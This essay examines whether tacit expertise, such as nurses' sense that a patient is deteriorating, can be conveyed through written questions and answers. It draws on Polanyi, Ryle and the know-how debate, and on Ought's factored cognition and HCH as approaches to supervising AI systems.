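# Tacit knowledge and whether expertise can be passed on through written questions and answers

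## Tacit knowledge, explicit questions and workers with limited context

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or skill that its holder has not put into words, whether or not they could with some effort. Examples are riding a bicycle, recognising a friend by their walk and feeling when bread dough has been kneaded enough. Explicit knowledge is stated in words, symbols or rules that another person or a machine can use, such as a recipe or a railway timetable. Philosophers and social scientists have argued since the 1940s over whether tacit knowledge can be put into words. The sociologist Harry Collins divides it into three kinds according to the obstacle to putting it into words. The argument matters in practice when people need someone's expertise, or its results, and can communicate with that person only in writing.

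An experienced hospital nurse may walk past a patient whose pulse, blood pressure and temperature are all normal and think that he is about to become seriously ill. If a doctor asks why, the nurse may be able to say little more than "he doesn't look right". In *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) extracted 170 descriptions of what had worried nurses from 18 studies of adult wards. They merged the synonyms into 37 signs and sorted those under ten headings. Many of the signs are plain observations, such as noisy breathing, clammy skin or a new pain. Others are harder to define, such as a patient being "just a bit paler" than before or a look in the eyes. The last heading, "knowing without a rationale", covers nurses who could not explain their worry at all.

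Thirteen of the studies drew on what nurses told researchers, and five analysed calls to emergency teams. The calls yielded only seven of the ten headings, omitting the patient's sense of feeling unwell, the nurse's impression of how the patient looked, and knowing without a rationale. Perhaps the records had no place for these reasons, or nurses gave only the reasons they could defend. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, a 2026 paper, lists difficulty articulating and justifying a concern among the barriers nurses face when the signs are subtle.

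Nurses who worry about a patient are often right. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four units of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. They identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers later read each case without knowing the score, and a majority of them confirmed 380, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time, and the others 79%. The risk of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% on an average patient-day and 5.8% after a score of 4. The worry itself may have caused some of that increase, since a nurse who raised the score nearly always called a doctor or another clinician as well.

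Hospitals also use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal measurements. A common measure of their accuracy is the chance that a patient who goes on to deteriorate gets a higher score than one who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports 0.62 to 0.78 for common early warning scores, while the Mayo nurses' worry reached at least 0.92 for transfers to intensive care. The figures come from different hospitals and different outcomes, so the comparison is rough. Like most real expertise, the nurses' worry was not purely intuitive. They could read the charts like anyone else, and Romero-Brufau's team could not tell how much of the accuracy came from conscious analysis. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 articles and concluded that the worry is both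 intuitive and deductive.

### Factored cognition

One proposal for solving hard problems depends entirely on what people can convey in writing. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the nonprofit research group Ought, describes it as composing "small and mostly context-free contributions from individual agents" who do not know the big picture. The hypothesis is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained, interpretable subtasks that are easier than the original. Ought had in mind subtasks of about ten minutes, the limit it set in its Relay Game, where programmers took turns working on a problem.

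A subtask is "self-contained" only if someone can solve it without knowing the wider task it belongs to. A person given part of a hard physics problem, for example, need not have seen the whole problem or know that it involves physics. This is much stricter than ordinary division of labour, in which the engineers who design a car's battery know that the battery is for a car, and everyone on a hospital ward knows who the patient is. Subtasks must also be "interpretable", meaning that a human reader can follow each question and answer.

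The result is a tree. A worker receives a question and may answer it, take notes or write subquestions. Each subquestion goes to another worker, who sees only that subquestion and returns an answer to the worker who asked. Since a book will not fit into a short question, Ought's designs also let workers pass along a pointer to a longer text, which the receiver can open piece by piece. Everyone in the tree is a limited-context worker, meaning a person or model that can read only a short text, works only briefly on each subquestion and remembers nothing about the task afterwards. Workers keep what they already knew, such as English, arithmetic and common sense.

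Ought's page illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and so do 100 assistants who are fast copies of you. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, there are 10,101 workers, including you. Together they do about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a working year, though nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the limit of this process and named it HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build this, but it precisely defines the judgment one person would reach with unlimited help of the same quality. Every copy starts out knowing what Hugh knows,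 so if Hugh isn't a nurse, none of the copies is either.

Interest in such trees comes largely from people who want to supervise AI systems. A person can train a system by grading its answers only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. Iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's scheme for training systems beyond that point, begins by training a model to imitate the output of a person working with helpers. Copies of that model then replace the helpers, the stronger team's output is used for the next round of training, and the cycle repeats. The hope is that every answer the models learn from rests on short written steps that people would endorse. Ought's 2022 tutorial *Factored Cognition*, which has the same title as the project page, calls a system built from such steps process-based and a system trained end to end by supervising its final results outcome-based. If trees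 of small steps turn out to be much weaker at some kinds of work, developers will have a strong incentive to do that work with systems whose reasoning nobody has followed.

### What the workers do without

A limited-context worker gets only a short text, whereas a trainee on a ward can also see a patient's face, hear their voice and feel a cold foot. In December 2018 Ought reported on seven online sessions, in most of which participants had about 90 seconds per question. The time limit seemed to make the problems harder than necessary, and Ought came to prefer a limit on length, such as 400 characters (around 70 words) of reading and writing. The overhead was large under either limit. Reading-comprehension questions that one person answers in five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours. Ought concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly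 hard", but warned that these experiments had probably not reached the difficult core of the problem.

The workers have no shared history either, with one another or with the case. Ward nurses rely heavily on that history to notice when a patient is deteriorating. Five of the studies in *What factors influence ward nurses’ recognition of and response to patient deterioration?* link recognition to knowing the patient, often because familiarity helped nurses notice very small changes, and one of them found that not knowing the patient hindered recognition. Byrne and colleagues likewise treat knowing the patient as the baseline from which a nurse's worry starts.

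Workers with limited context also lack practice, and the only feedback they get is what someone writes down. Romero-Brufau's team point out that nurses get the repeated, focused observation and the quick, consistent feedback that people need to learn to recognise patterns. A nurse who worries about a patient at noon often knows by evening whether the worry was justified, whereas a worker who answers one question and then forgets it never learns whether the answer was right.

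These limits are deliberate. Workers who stayed with a problem for months would build up habits and hunches that no record shows, and factored cognition is meant to record everything. It therefore shuts out the main way people acquire tacit knowledge on the job.

### One judgment in five questions

Suppose the patient is a seventy-year-old man who had bowel surgery two days ago. Someone at the bedside has typed up notes, and the tree is used to decide from them whether he is in danger. A reasonable split of the nurse's judgment might look like this.

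| Written question | What the worker reads | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Has his breathing changed since yesterday? | Two days of breathing rates and oxygen readings | A rise from 16 to 19 breaths a minute is within the normal range, so the answer is "no". The figures leave out that he now pauses in mid-sentence. |
| Has his skin changed? | One line: "slightly pale, feet cool" | How pale he usually is. The worker has never seen him. |
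| Is he behaving unlike himself? | The night notes: slept badly, moved to the chair, rang four times | What he is normally like. Four rings mean more from a man who never rings. |
| Is his recovery on course? | The operation record and a typical timetable | Whether half a day's delay matters in view of the other answers. |
| Given these four answers, should a doctor come now? | Four short replies | Every sign that a worker thought too slight to mention, and the order in which the signs appeared. |

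The fifth worker can get the answer wrong even if the first four do their jobs competently. Suppose that patients like this one have a 1% chance of deteriorating, and that each of the four signs is twice as common in those who do. One sign raises the chance to about 2%, which hardly justifies waking a doctor. If the signs are independent, all four together multiply the odds by sixteen and raise the chance to about 14%. But if each of the four workers reports a weak sign as "nothing alarming", the fifth receives four reassurances and cannot work out that the risk is that high.

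Nurses who care for premature babies describe the same trap. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 of them about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it. Nearly every sign of the disease has a harmless explanation when it occurs alone, and most babies in intensive care show some of the signs at some point. Experienced nurses check each sign against the baby's chart, watch how the signs cluster over time and know what should come next if the baby has the disease. Textbooks at the time often listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones.

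Yet Militello also got much of this into words. Her interviews lasted an hour and a half to two hours. Each began with a real incident, and the interviewers drew up a timeline and asked what the nurse had noticed and suspected at each point. The interviews produced rules that a stranger can read. One or two early signs in the gut should arouse suspicion. Two or more, together with signs of infection, are usually reason to notify a doctor or the charge nurse. Any late sign is reason to get help immediately. A tree could use those rules if its workers passed weak signs upward instead of discarding them. So a patient interviewer with the right questions could get the nurses to explain at least part of what they had never written down. Militello did not test whether new nurses who read the rules catch the disease sooner. The most experienced nurses also did not differ much from the less experienced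 ones, who all had at least two years in nursing.

Other researchers have turned nurses' intuition into a form. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, comment on a scale by Haegdorens and colleagues on which a nurse rates nine items, among them gaze, skin colour and facial expression, from 0 to 2. The total is a single number, so it can be passed on even when very little else can. But the person who enters a 2 for "gaze" must be able to see the gaze and know that it is wrong, so the form still depends on tacit knowledge at the bedside. Writing the questions takes expertise as well. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses, found that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things, and someone who has never noticed restlessness as a warning is unlikely to write a question about it.

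### Transmitting, reproducing and checking

Whether the tree works depends on what it is for. Its purpose might be to transmit expertise, which means enabling the receiver to do what the expert does. For example, a student who has read the questions and answers could then spot the next patient on the ward unaided. It might instead be to reproduce the expert's performance, so that the system flags the same patients as early as the nurse would, though no single member could. Or it might be to check whether an alarm the nurse has already raised is right.

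People often argue against one of these claims and think they have refuted the others. For example, the fact that nobody becomes a good nurse without years of practice is a serious objection to transmitting expertise through text. It does not apply to reproduction, which does not require any worker to become a nurse. Similarly, a crowd of clerks who can each add and multiply single digits can together multiply two enormous numbers without any of them getting better at long multiplication. Evidence that the judgment cannot be divided among workers would count against reproduction, for instance if each sign can be interpreted only in light of all the others.

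People may be able to check a result even when they cannot reproduce it. Anyone can verify a completed Sudoku, for example, including people who could never have completed it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives this as one reason why the group switched in March of that year from "factored generation", in which participants split up the task itself, to "factored evaluation", in which they split up the job of judging answers. Another reason was that if experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small pieces. The Mayo study contains a human example of checking. Its reviewers confirmed most of the alarms from case summaries and medical records, without any contact with the patients, though they were clinicians and had the benefit of hindsight.

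Checking answers is also difficult because the expert may be lying. In Ought's experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and other judges, under the same reading limit, settled each disputed answer. By late 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without reaching a decision. In a later experiment on claims about film reviews, Ought (2020) found that judges who split up the argument told true claims from false ones better than chance across a range of settings, while those who evaluated a claim without splitting up the argument did no better than chance. Ought called the analysis exploratory and acknowledged limitations in its method.

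Some objections do apply to all three aims, and the most common is that the evidence was never written down. Ought's judges could rely on quotations from the review, which neither expert could fake. But a nurse who is worried by the look in a patient's eyes has nothing to quote unless someone has described that look in writing.

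## Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell

The best-known account of why the nurse may have nothing to quote comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a physical chemist from Budapest who also had a doctorate in medicine. According to infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he left Germany for Britain when Hitler came to power, became professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, and moved to a chair in social sciences there in 1948. He published his theory of knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and gave a shorter version in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell".

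### Relying on one thing to attend to another

Someone driving in a nail watches the nail, but also feels the handle of the hammer against their palm and uses that feeling to guide the next stroke without examining it. Tsoukas (2002) notes in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that the hammer was one of Polanyi's favourite examples. Polanyi distinguished focal awareness, which is awareness of whatever a person is attending to (here, the nail), from subsidiary awareness, which is awareness of the things they rely on in order to attend to it (here, the feeling in the palm). He called these things particulars or clues. A person attends from the clues to the whole they make up.

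Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes someone learning to feel their way with a stick. At first they feel the stick jerking against their hand. With practice they stop noticing the jerks and feel the far end knocking against things, as a dentist does when exploring a cavity with a probe, though the pressure still reaches their fingers. Polanyi says that the object at the tip has become the meaning of the jerks.

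People recognise faces in the same way, but without a tool. In *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Gulick lists hair colour, type of nose and position of the cheekbones as clues people rely on while attending to the whole face. Polanyi thought doctors recognise diseases in much the same way. Tsoukas quotes one of his examples, in which a medical student learns to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs with "a few spidery blotches between them", and the experts seem to be making things up. If he perseveres, he starts to see scars and signs of disease. By then he relies on what he has learned about X-rays as the dentist relies on the probe.

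Subsidiary awareness can be conscious or unconscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of controlling their body but could not explain how they keep their balance. As an example of the unconscious kind, Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a millionfold.

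### When attention moves to the clues

Polanyi believed that nobody can be focally and subsidiarily aware of the same thing at once. His reason was logical, that you cannot rely on something in order to attend to something else while attending exclusively to the first thing. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball, and a person who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue soon hears a meaningless noise. The word "exclusively" makes Polanyi's claim close to true by definition. Experiments are needed to show how much harm a partial shift of attention does, and psychologists have since tested this by asking people to put faces and skills into words.

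The conflict also lasts only while attention is shifted. A pianist can study her fingering in the morning and play the piece in the evening. Polanyi accepted that motion studies, which break a skill down into elementary movements, can help in training, and that examining the parts of a face separately deepens our understanding of it if we then put them back together. So his argument does not show that a nurse cannot list the signs after work. Militello's nurses did something similar when they went back over past incidents.

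The argument is more troubling for a tree of workers. Polanyi observed that a clue looks different in isolation, and that some clues are too slight to notice alone. A worker who is asked only about a patient's breathing focuses on the breathing itself, and nobody in the tree relies on the breathing in order to attend to the patient. The worker at the top can still combine the replies, but only by reasoning from one statement to another. Tsoukas explains that Polanyi thought this differed from recognition because a person can go back over a proof or a legal argument and check each step without losing anything, but loses hold of the whole when going back to the separate clues. People who want to supervise AI systems prefer written reasoning because they can check it. Polanyi gives them grounds to expect that it will sometimes perform worse than recognition, but he does not measure how much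 worse.

### Does all knowledge rest on tacit knowing?

Polanyi's stronger thesis is that no knowledge is wholly explicit. Even a map, which seems as explicit as knowledge can be, relies on tacit knowledge, because a traveller must find their own position on it, trace a route and match the route to the landmarks around them. Written instructions could explain how to do this, but the traveller would still have to match the instructions to the map and the street.

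Polanyi argued that words present the same difficulty, because definitions of words for things in the world must eventually rely on pointing at examples, and the learner then has to work out what the examples have in common. For example, people all count as human even though they differ in every particular. A list of human features would not solve the problem, because features such as noses also differ from person to person. He concluded that "all knowledge has the structure of tacit knowledge". In his 1966 paper "The Logic of Tacit Inference", he applied the idea to science and argued that explicit inference cannot achieve discovery.

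Every text seems to need a reader with some skill that the text does not supply. This is true of both a nurse's notes and a railway timetable, yet millions of people read timetables correctly. The thesis therefore cannot explain why some expertise is so much harder to write down than the rest. Timetables work because their readers already share the necessary skills. A written answer can likewise work for a limited-context worker if it demands only skills that the worker already has.

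### Four readings of "cannot tell"

The statement that people cannot tell what they know might mean that nobody has yet put the knowledge into words, that the person who has it cannot do so, that nobody can, or that hearing it explained does not give the listener the skill. These claims have very different consequences, and Polanyi's example of recognising a face does not support them all equally.

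A witness to a robbery may leave out the thief's broken tooth because nobody asked about teeth. A better question would bring out that detail, but questions eventually stop helping. Polanyi points out that any description we can give of a person usually fits millions of others, yet we could tell that person from all of them at a glance.

The witness therefore knows something that they cannot put into words, even when asked. Polanyi describes how the British police let witnesses pick out features they might not be able to describe. The police kept a file of 550 slides showing different eyes, lips, chins and other features. The witness picked the ones closest to the face they remembered, and the police assembled a composite picture from them.

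Suppose the 550 slides covered five features, with 110 slides each. They would make about 16 billion different faces. The witness's choice could be recorded as five numbers, and a clerk in another city with the same file could rebuild the picture from them. So whether people can tell what they know depends partly on the means they have to express it. Polanyi replied to a similar point about motion studies that people had the knowledge before anyone found a way to express it. This is true, but he thereby concedes that someone may find a way. The witness also can't say how they match slides to a memory, so the method conveys the face but not the skill of recognising it.

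Composites also had limits, so the police could use them only as one clue among others. Even a photograph is sometimes not enough to identify someone. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of his suspected accomplice, a man named Gold, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking about.

There is much less evidence that nobody can tell what distinguishes a face. In an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary that Polanyi cites, people saw nonsense syllables flash up, and electric shocks followed some of them. The subjects came to expect a shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked. The experimenters knew which syllables they were. Polanyi adds that people can readily observe clues of this kind once someone has identified them. Face-recognition software now matches people using lists of numbers computed from photographs,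 though it may not use the same clues as people do. The experiments Polanyi cites show only that the subjects could not identify the clues they used. They do not establish his broader claim that nobody can identify every clue behind a perception.

A person given such a list of numbers would still not recognise the face in the street, because being told what distinguishes it does not give them the skill. Polanyi explicitly uses "cannot tell" in this sense. He says that when a teacher gives instructions, the pupil has to bridge a gap by their own effort, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell them. This is an obstacle to transmitting expertise, but less of one to reproducing performance, because a clerk with a list of measurements, a photograph and a ruler might identify the man slowly without ever learning to recognise him.

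### Maxims

Polanyi used the word "maxims" for rules that help only people who already have part of the skill. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that Tsoukas quotes, he says that maxims can guide an art only if a person can integrate them into their practical knowledge of it, and that "they cannot replace that knowledge". "Knead until the dough is elastic" is a maxim. A baker knows from practice how elastic dough feels, but someone who has never touched dough does not know when to stop. A reader needs much less experience to follow "Bake for 35 minutes at 220 degrees".

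Expert rules often mix explicit and tacit knowledge. Militello's rule about when to notify a doctor, for example, depends partly on the number of early signs in a baby's gut. Any worker can count the signs, but the rule won't help a worker who can't judge whether a belly is swollen enough to count as one. The worker may not realise that anything is missing, because the rule is in plain English and seems complete. The expert who wrote it may not notice either, because experts fill the gap without thinking.

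A worker who does not know what "elastic" means can ask, and may learn that the dough should spring back when pressed. They can then ask how fast. Polanyi would say that each answer is another rule that someone has to apply, so questions can never remove the need for tacit skill. But the worker only needs to keep asking until an answer relies on skills they already have, such as watching a dent in dough and counting seconds. Polanyi's argument does not settle whether a particular piece of expertise can be broken down that far, so people have to find out by trying.

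A rule may also mean different things to different people. Lowney, who applies Polanyi's ideas to ethics, argues that the moral law is a procedure for the student and an incomplete expression of a tacit way of being for the moral virtuoso. He adds that following procedures helps prepare the student for the virtuoso's understanding. A worker who forgets each task when it ends can follow the procedure but doesn't gain that preparation from it.

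### Is the ineffable shown or only asserted?

Critics object that Polanyi asserts more often than he shows that some knowledge is ineffable, meaning impossible to put into words. In *Personal Knowledge*, he says that an experienced surgeon's knowledge of how the organs fit together is ineffable. He imagines that all bodies are identical and that a student has pictures of a thousand thin slices through one. He argues that the pictures would fully determine the arrangement of the organs, yet the student still would not know it. But if the slices, in order, determine the arrangement, then someone has stated it, and the student lacks the ability to picture it. Computers now build three-dimensional images from the slices that hospital scanners record. The example shows that a full description need not produce understanding, which is a weaker claim than that no full description exists.

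Polanyi's wording has added to the confusion. According to the Polish article *Kłopoty z wiedzą niejawną (tacit knowledge)*, the phrase "tacit knowledge" appears only twice in *Personal Knowledge*, with a different meaning each time. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry reports Harry Collins's complaint that Polanyi often made an ordinary part of life sound mystical.

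Polanyi's defenders reply that this criticism mistakes a process for a store of hidden statements. He usually wrote of "tacit knowing", and Gulick says that the act of knowing mattered more to him than the knowledge it produces. So the same thing can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. A driver relies on the gears while attending to the road, while a mechanic attends to the gears. Tsoukas uses this account against the management theorists Nonaka and Takeuchi, who write of converting tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge as if it only needed translating. But he argues that skilled people can notice distinctions and features they had missed by talking about how they do things.

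The reply shows that Polanyi did not believe in secret sentences, but it makes his theory less useful for predicting what people can convey in writing. We cannot tell whether a mechanic could write a good manual from the fact that the driver relies on the gears without attending to them. Henry regards Polanyi's and Collins's inquiries as complementary. Polanyi wanted to explain how people solve problems and make scientific discoveries, and he gave less attention to Collins's question of which tacit knowledge people could make explicit under the right circumstances.

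## Whether knowing how can be reduced to knowing rules

Before Polanyi, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had built an argument on the fact that someone has to apply every rule. He made it in the 1940s, in the paper "Knowing How and Knowing That" and the book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as make a pie. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting instructions in their heads and then carrying them out. If skill worked like that, an expert could pass it on by writing down the instructions.

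### Ryle's regress

Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises:

1. A person who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use their knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.

Suppose a cook salts a soup using her knowledge of how to do it, and that this knowledge is knowledge of a fact, perhaps that a litre needs about a teaspoon. To use that fact she must consider it. But considering a fact is also something she does, so she must know how to do that, which means knowing and considering a further fact. She would have to consider infinitely many facts before she could salt the soup. Since people do salt soup, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the claim that know-how consists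 in knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he summed up the argument by saying that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that.

Critics of Gilbert Ryle's regress argument reject different premises. Carl Ginet argued in 1975 that people can use what they know without considering it. Someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob and pushing the door will open it, and uses that knowledge automatically, without putting it into words or otherwise thinking about it. Others reply that only intentional actions require know-how. A clown who tumbles on purpose knows how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips may not know how. A driver who brakes at a red light may consider the fact that it is red without intending to, so considering it requires no know-how and the regress stops.

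These replies explain well how a cook's mind works, but they help much less with a tree of written questions. A worker in the tree gets guidance only as text, and has to read and think about it before using it. The premise that Ginet rejects for people in general is therefore close to true of that worker by design.

Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, applies the regress to instructions. To follow instructions that involve a screw, a person must know what screws and screwdrivers are and how to use them. If every skill depended on instructions, following one set would require another, and so on forever. So people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

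Choosing between rules raises the same problem. In Brian Weatherson's 2017 version of the regress, a person shows intelligence by applying the right rule to a situation, even unintentionally. If that also takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, the person needs to apply the right further fact to choose the rule. Intellectualists can answer that a good choice is evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. That answer still implies that people sometimes pick the right rule without using another rule to pick it.

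### Carroll's tortoise and Wittgenstein's pupil

Ryle also borrowed a regress from Lewis Carroll, who in 1895 published a dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding premises but never persuades him. The same could happen with Militello's rules for nurses. A worker might accept that any late sign of the bowel disease is a reason to get help, and that this baby has a late sign, but not see that it is time to get help. A colleague could write, "If both of those are true, get help," and the worker could accept that too without drawing the conclusion. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how", and that people show this knowledge by acting on the rule, whether or not they can recite it.

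One reply is that such a worker doesn't understand the word "if", because anyone who understands it is disposed to draw the conclusion. This reply depends on a disputed theory of meaning. Anyone who gives it also concedes much of what matters here, since they accept that understanding a sentence is partly an ability to do something with it.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to write out the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he is going on in the same way. The teacher could explain further, but the pupil might interpret the explanation unexpectedly too, because any finite list of examples and explanations fits more than one rule. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that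 people acquire it through training in a shared practice. Collins later drew on this for his account of collective tacit knowledge.

A worker who gets stuck like Carroll's tortoise can at least report it. A worker like Wittgenstein's pupil gives a confident wrong answer and sees no reason to ask anything. The worker who asked the question may also miss the error, especially if the first thousand answers were right.

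### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Know-how seems to require more than ability, though Ryle is often read as equating the two. Kotzee (2016), in *Learning How*, repeats David Carr's example of a dancer whose improvised movements happen to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. The dancer can produce the signals but does not know how to signal a poem.

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a form of knowing that. They argued partly from grammar. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows an answer to the question "Where can I find one?" By analogy, someone who knows how to make pasta knows an answer to the question "How could I make pasta?" They know, of at least one way to make pasta, that they could make it that way. Critics reply that English may be misleading here, because French speakers say that Pierre "knows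 to swim" (*sait nager*), with no question word.

The more serious difficulty is that people can know the right fact and still be unable to do the thing. Suppose a swimming instructor points at someone in the pool and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner correctly believes this but would still drown in deep water. Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner does not know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", meaning a practical way of thinking about something. For example, John may believe that a certain man's trousers are on fire without realising that he himself is that man. In their view, a swimmer and a beginner can likewise know the same fact about a stroke but think of the stroke in different ways.

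### Can the practical mode be written down?

Critics have called practical modes obscure ever since, and *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) examined them again more than two decades later. According to Kotzee, John Koethe objects that they restart Ryle's regress. If a swimmer must know how to carry out the stroke as well as know that it is a way to swim, then intellectualists have to explain that further know-how too, presumably as knowledge of another fact.

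Glick makes a different objection in *Practical modes of presentation*. A pianist playing a difficult piece can think of her finger movements as "these movements", and may be surprised when she later reads an exact description of them. Glick accepts that she may have a special way of thinking about the movements, but suggests that she has it because she already knows how to play. Intellectualists need the way of thinking to explain the skill. If Glick is right, writing down the practical thought would not help a beginner, because only people with the skill could think it.

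Stanley argues that, in a sense, know-how can always be put into words. A punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe his technique can still demonstrate it and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." He expresses what he knows, but the sentence is useless in writing because readers cannot see what "this" refers to.

Carlotta Pavese gives the clearest account of practical modes, comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations the system can already perform and ways of combining them. Similarly, a person thinks of a task practically if they represent it through instructions they can execute. An expert could write down such a breakdown, but readers could use it as a program only if they were already able to perform the smallest steps. Otherwise, they would have only a description of the task.

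Some of those steps may also be too small for anyone to give as instructions. The amnesic patient HM, who could not form new memories of facts or events, practised tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over ten trials, although he needed to hear what the task was each time. Being told what to do does not explain why his tenth star was better than his first. He had retained something he could not report, and a worker who remembers nothing between questions does not retain even that.

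### Learning how by being told

Philosophers use "testimony" for what people learn by accepting someone's word. Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, asked whether people can acquire know-how this way, and noted that we learn much from others without accepting what they say as true. Cath, in *Social Epistemology and Knowing-How*, quotes Hawley's example of a swimming textbook. An intellectualist can grant that Hawley learns from the book that a certain stroke is a way for her to swim, but deny that she gets the practical mode of presentation from it, because "for that, I need to practise".

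Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, used the difficulty of passing on know-how by telling to argue against intellectualism. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, she normally comes to know it too. But if he knows how to ride a bicycle and tells her how, she does not thereby know how to ride one, even if she trusts and understands him. Poston concluded that know-how must be a different kind of state from factual knowledge, which passes easily from one person to another.

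Cath, in *Intellectualism and Testimony*, replies that Bill never had the knowledge Hannah needs. She would have to know that she could ride this way in her normal physical state. Before she has trained, that is false, so Bill cannot know it or pass it on to her. But if Bill tells her to open a door by entering 4359 and pulling up the handle, she immediately learns how to open it, because she can already press buttons and pull handles.

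Cath's reply may not rescue intellectualism. Glick imagines a swimmer, Mary, who forgets how to swim though her body has not changed. After watching a recording of herself swimming the day before, she knows that this is how she can swim in her present state, yet she would still drown. But the contrast between the door and the bicycle does not depend on intellectualism being true. Telling works when the hearer can already do each part and needs only to learn which to combine.

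Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, thinks people can learn more skills by being told how than Poston allows. Poston argues that a fisherman who learns a complicated knot, the Bimini Twist, from a description is only applying his existing skill with knots. Peet replies with the example of Bill, who has never tied a knot and barely knows what one is. Someone tells him to fold a string over itself, pass the end under the loop and pull tight. If Bill understands each step and can hold them all in mind, he now knows how to tie an overhand knot.

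Peet adds that a sufficiently gifted person could plausibly learn any task like this if they had all the necessary concepts. This condition is demanding because, as he accepts, people acquire many of the concepts most easily by practising, such as those for the bodily sensations a cyclist has to respond to. He also distinguishes knowing how to do something from being able to do it, since a pianist who loses her hands still knows how to play. So if Hannah understood everything about cycling, Peet would say that she knew how to ride even if she still fell off, though that knowledge would be of little use to someone who needed her to ride.

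### Directions, a recipe and a swimming stroke

Directions to a station are similar to the door code. "Turn left outside the hotel, take the second right and walk to the end" is enough for a visitor who can walk, count streets and tell left from right. A visitor who cannot find the hotel entrance can ask, and another sentence will probably solve the problem.

The instruction to heat custard until it coats the back of a spoon is a maxim in Polanyi's sense. A recipe writer can instead specify about 80°C and recommend a thermometer. A beginner may then make custard as good as a practised cook's without acquiring the expertise to judge it by eye.

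A reader can understand every word of a description of swimming and still be unable to stay afloat. Glick's description of one stroke includes a scissor-like kick while the arms drag downward and back through the water. A longer description could add the timing of each breath, but a beginner can't yet coordinate the movements in water, and no instrument can do it for them. The same description might be very useful to someone who already swims and wants to correct their kick.

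### What the workers must already be able to do

Every tree of written questions therefore needs workers who can do some things without instructions. They must be able to read, see when a conclusion follows and recognise which rule fits a case. Defenders of factored cognition accept this, since Ought's workers and the copies of Hugh in HCH all start with some abilities.

Ryle's regress argument rules out a tree in which all the competence comes from the text, but it doesn't show how much competence the workers must already have. A computer processor has a small set of basic operations, such as adding and comparing numbers, and programmers have combined them into programs that play chess better than any person. Ryle's argument doesn't settle whether the smallest usable steps in recognising a sick patient are just as simple or include seeing that someone's gaze is wrong, which takes experience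 at the bedside.

The difficulty of learning from testimony also does not show that a tree cannot reproduce an expert's performance. In later work that Cath discusses, Hawley distinguishes apprentices, who want to learn a skill, from clients, who want someone to fix the drains and don't want to become plumbers. Poston and his critics disagree about apprentices, but someone who asks a tree a question is a client. Cath also cites Alexander Bird's argument that a group can know how to do something that none of its members knows how to do, because each knows how to do a different part. This requires dividing the task so that each part is something some member can do, and the workers in a tree must also pass on in writing whatever the next person needs.

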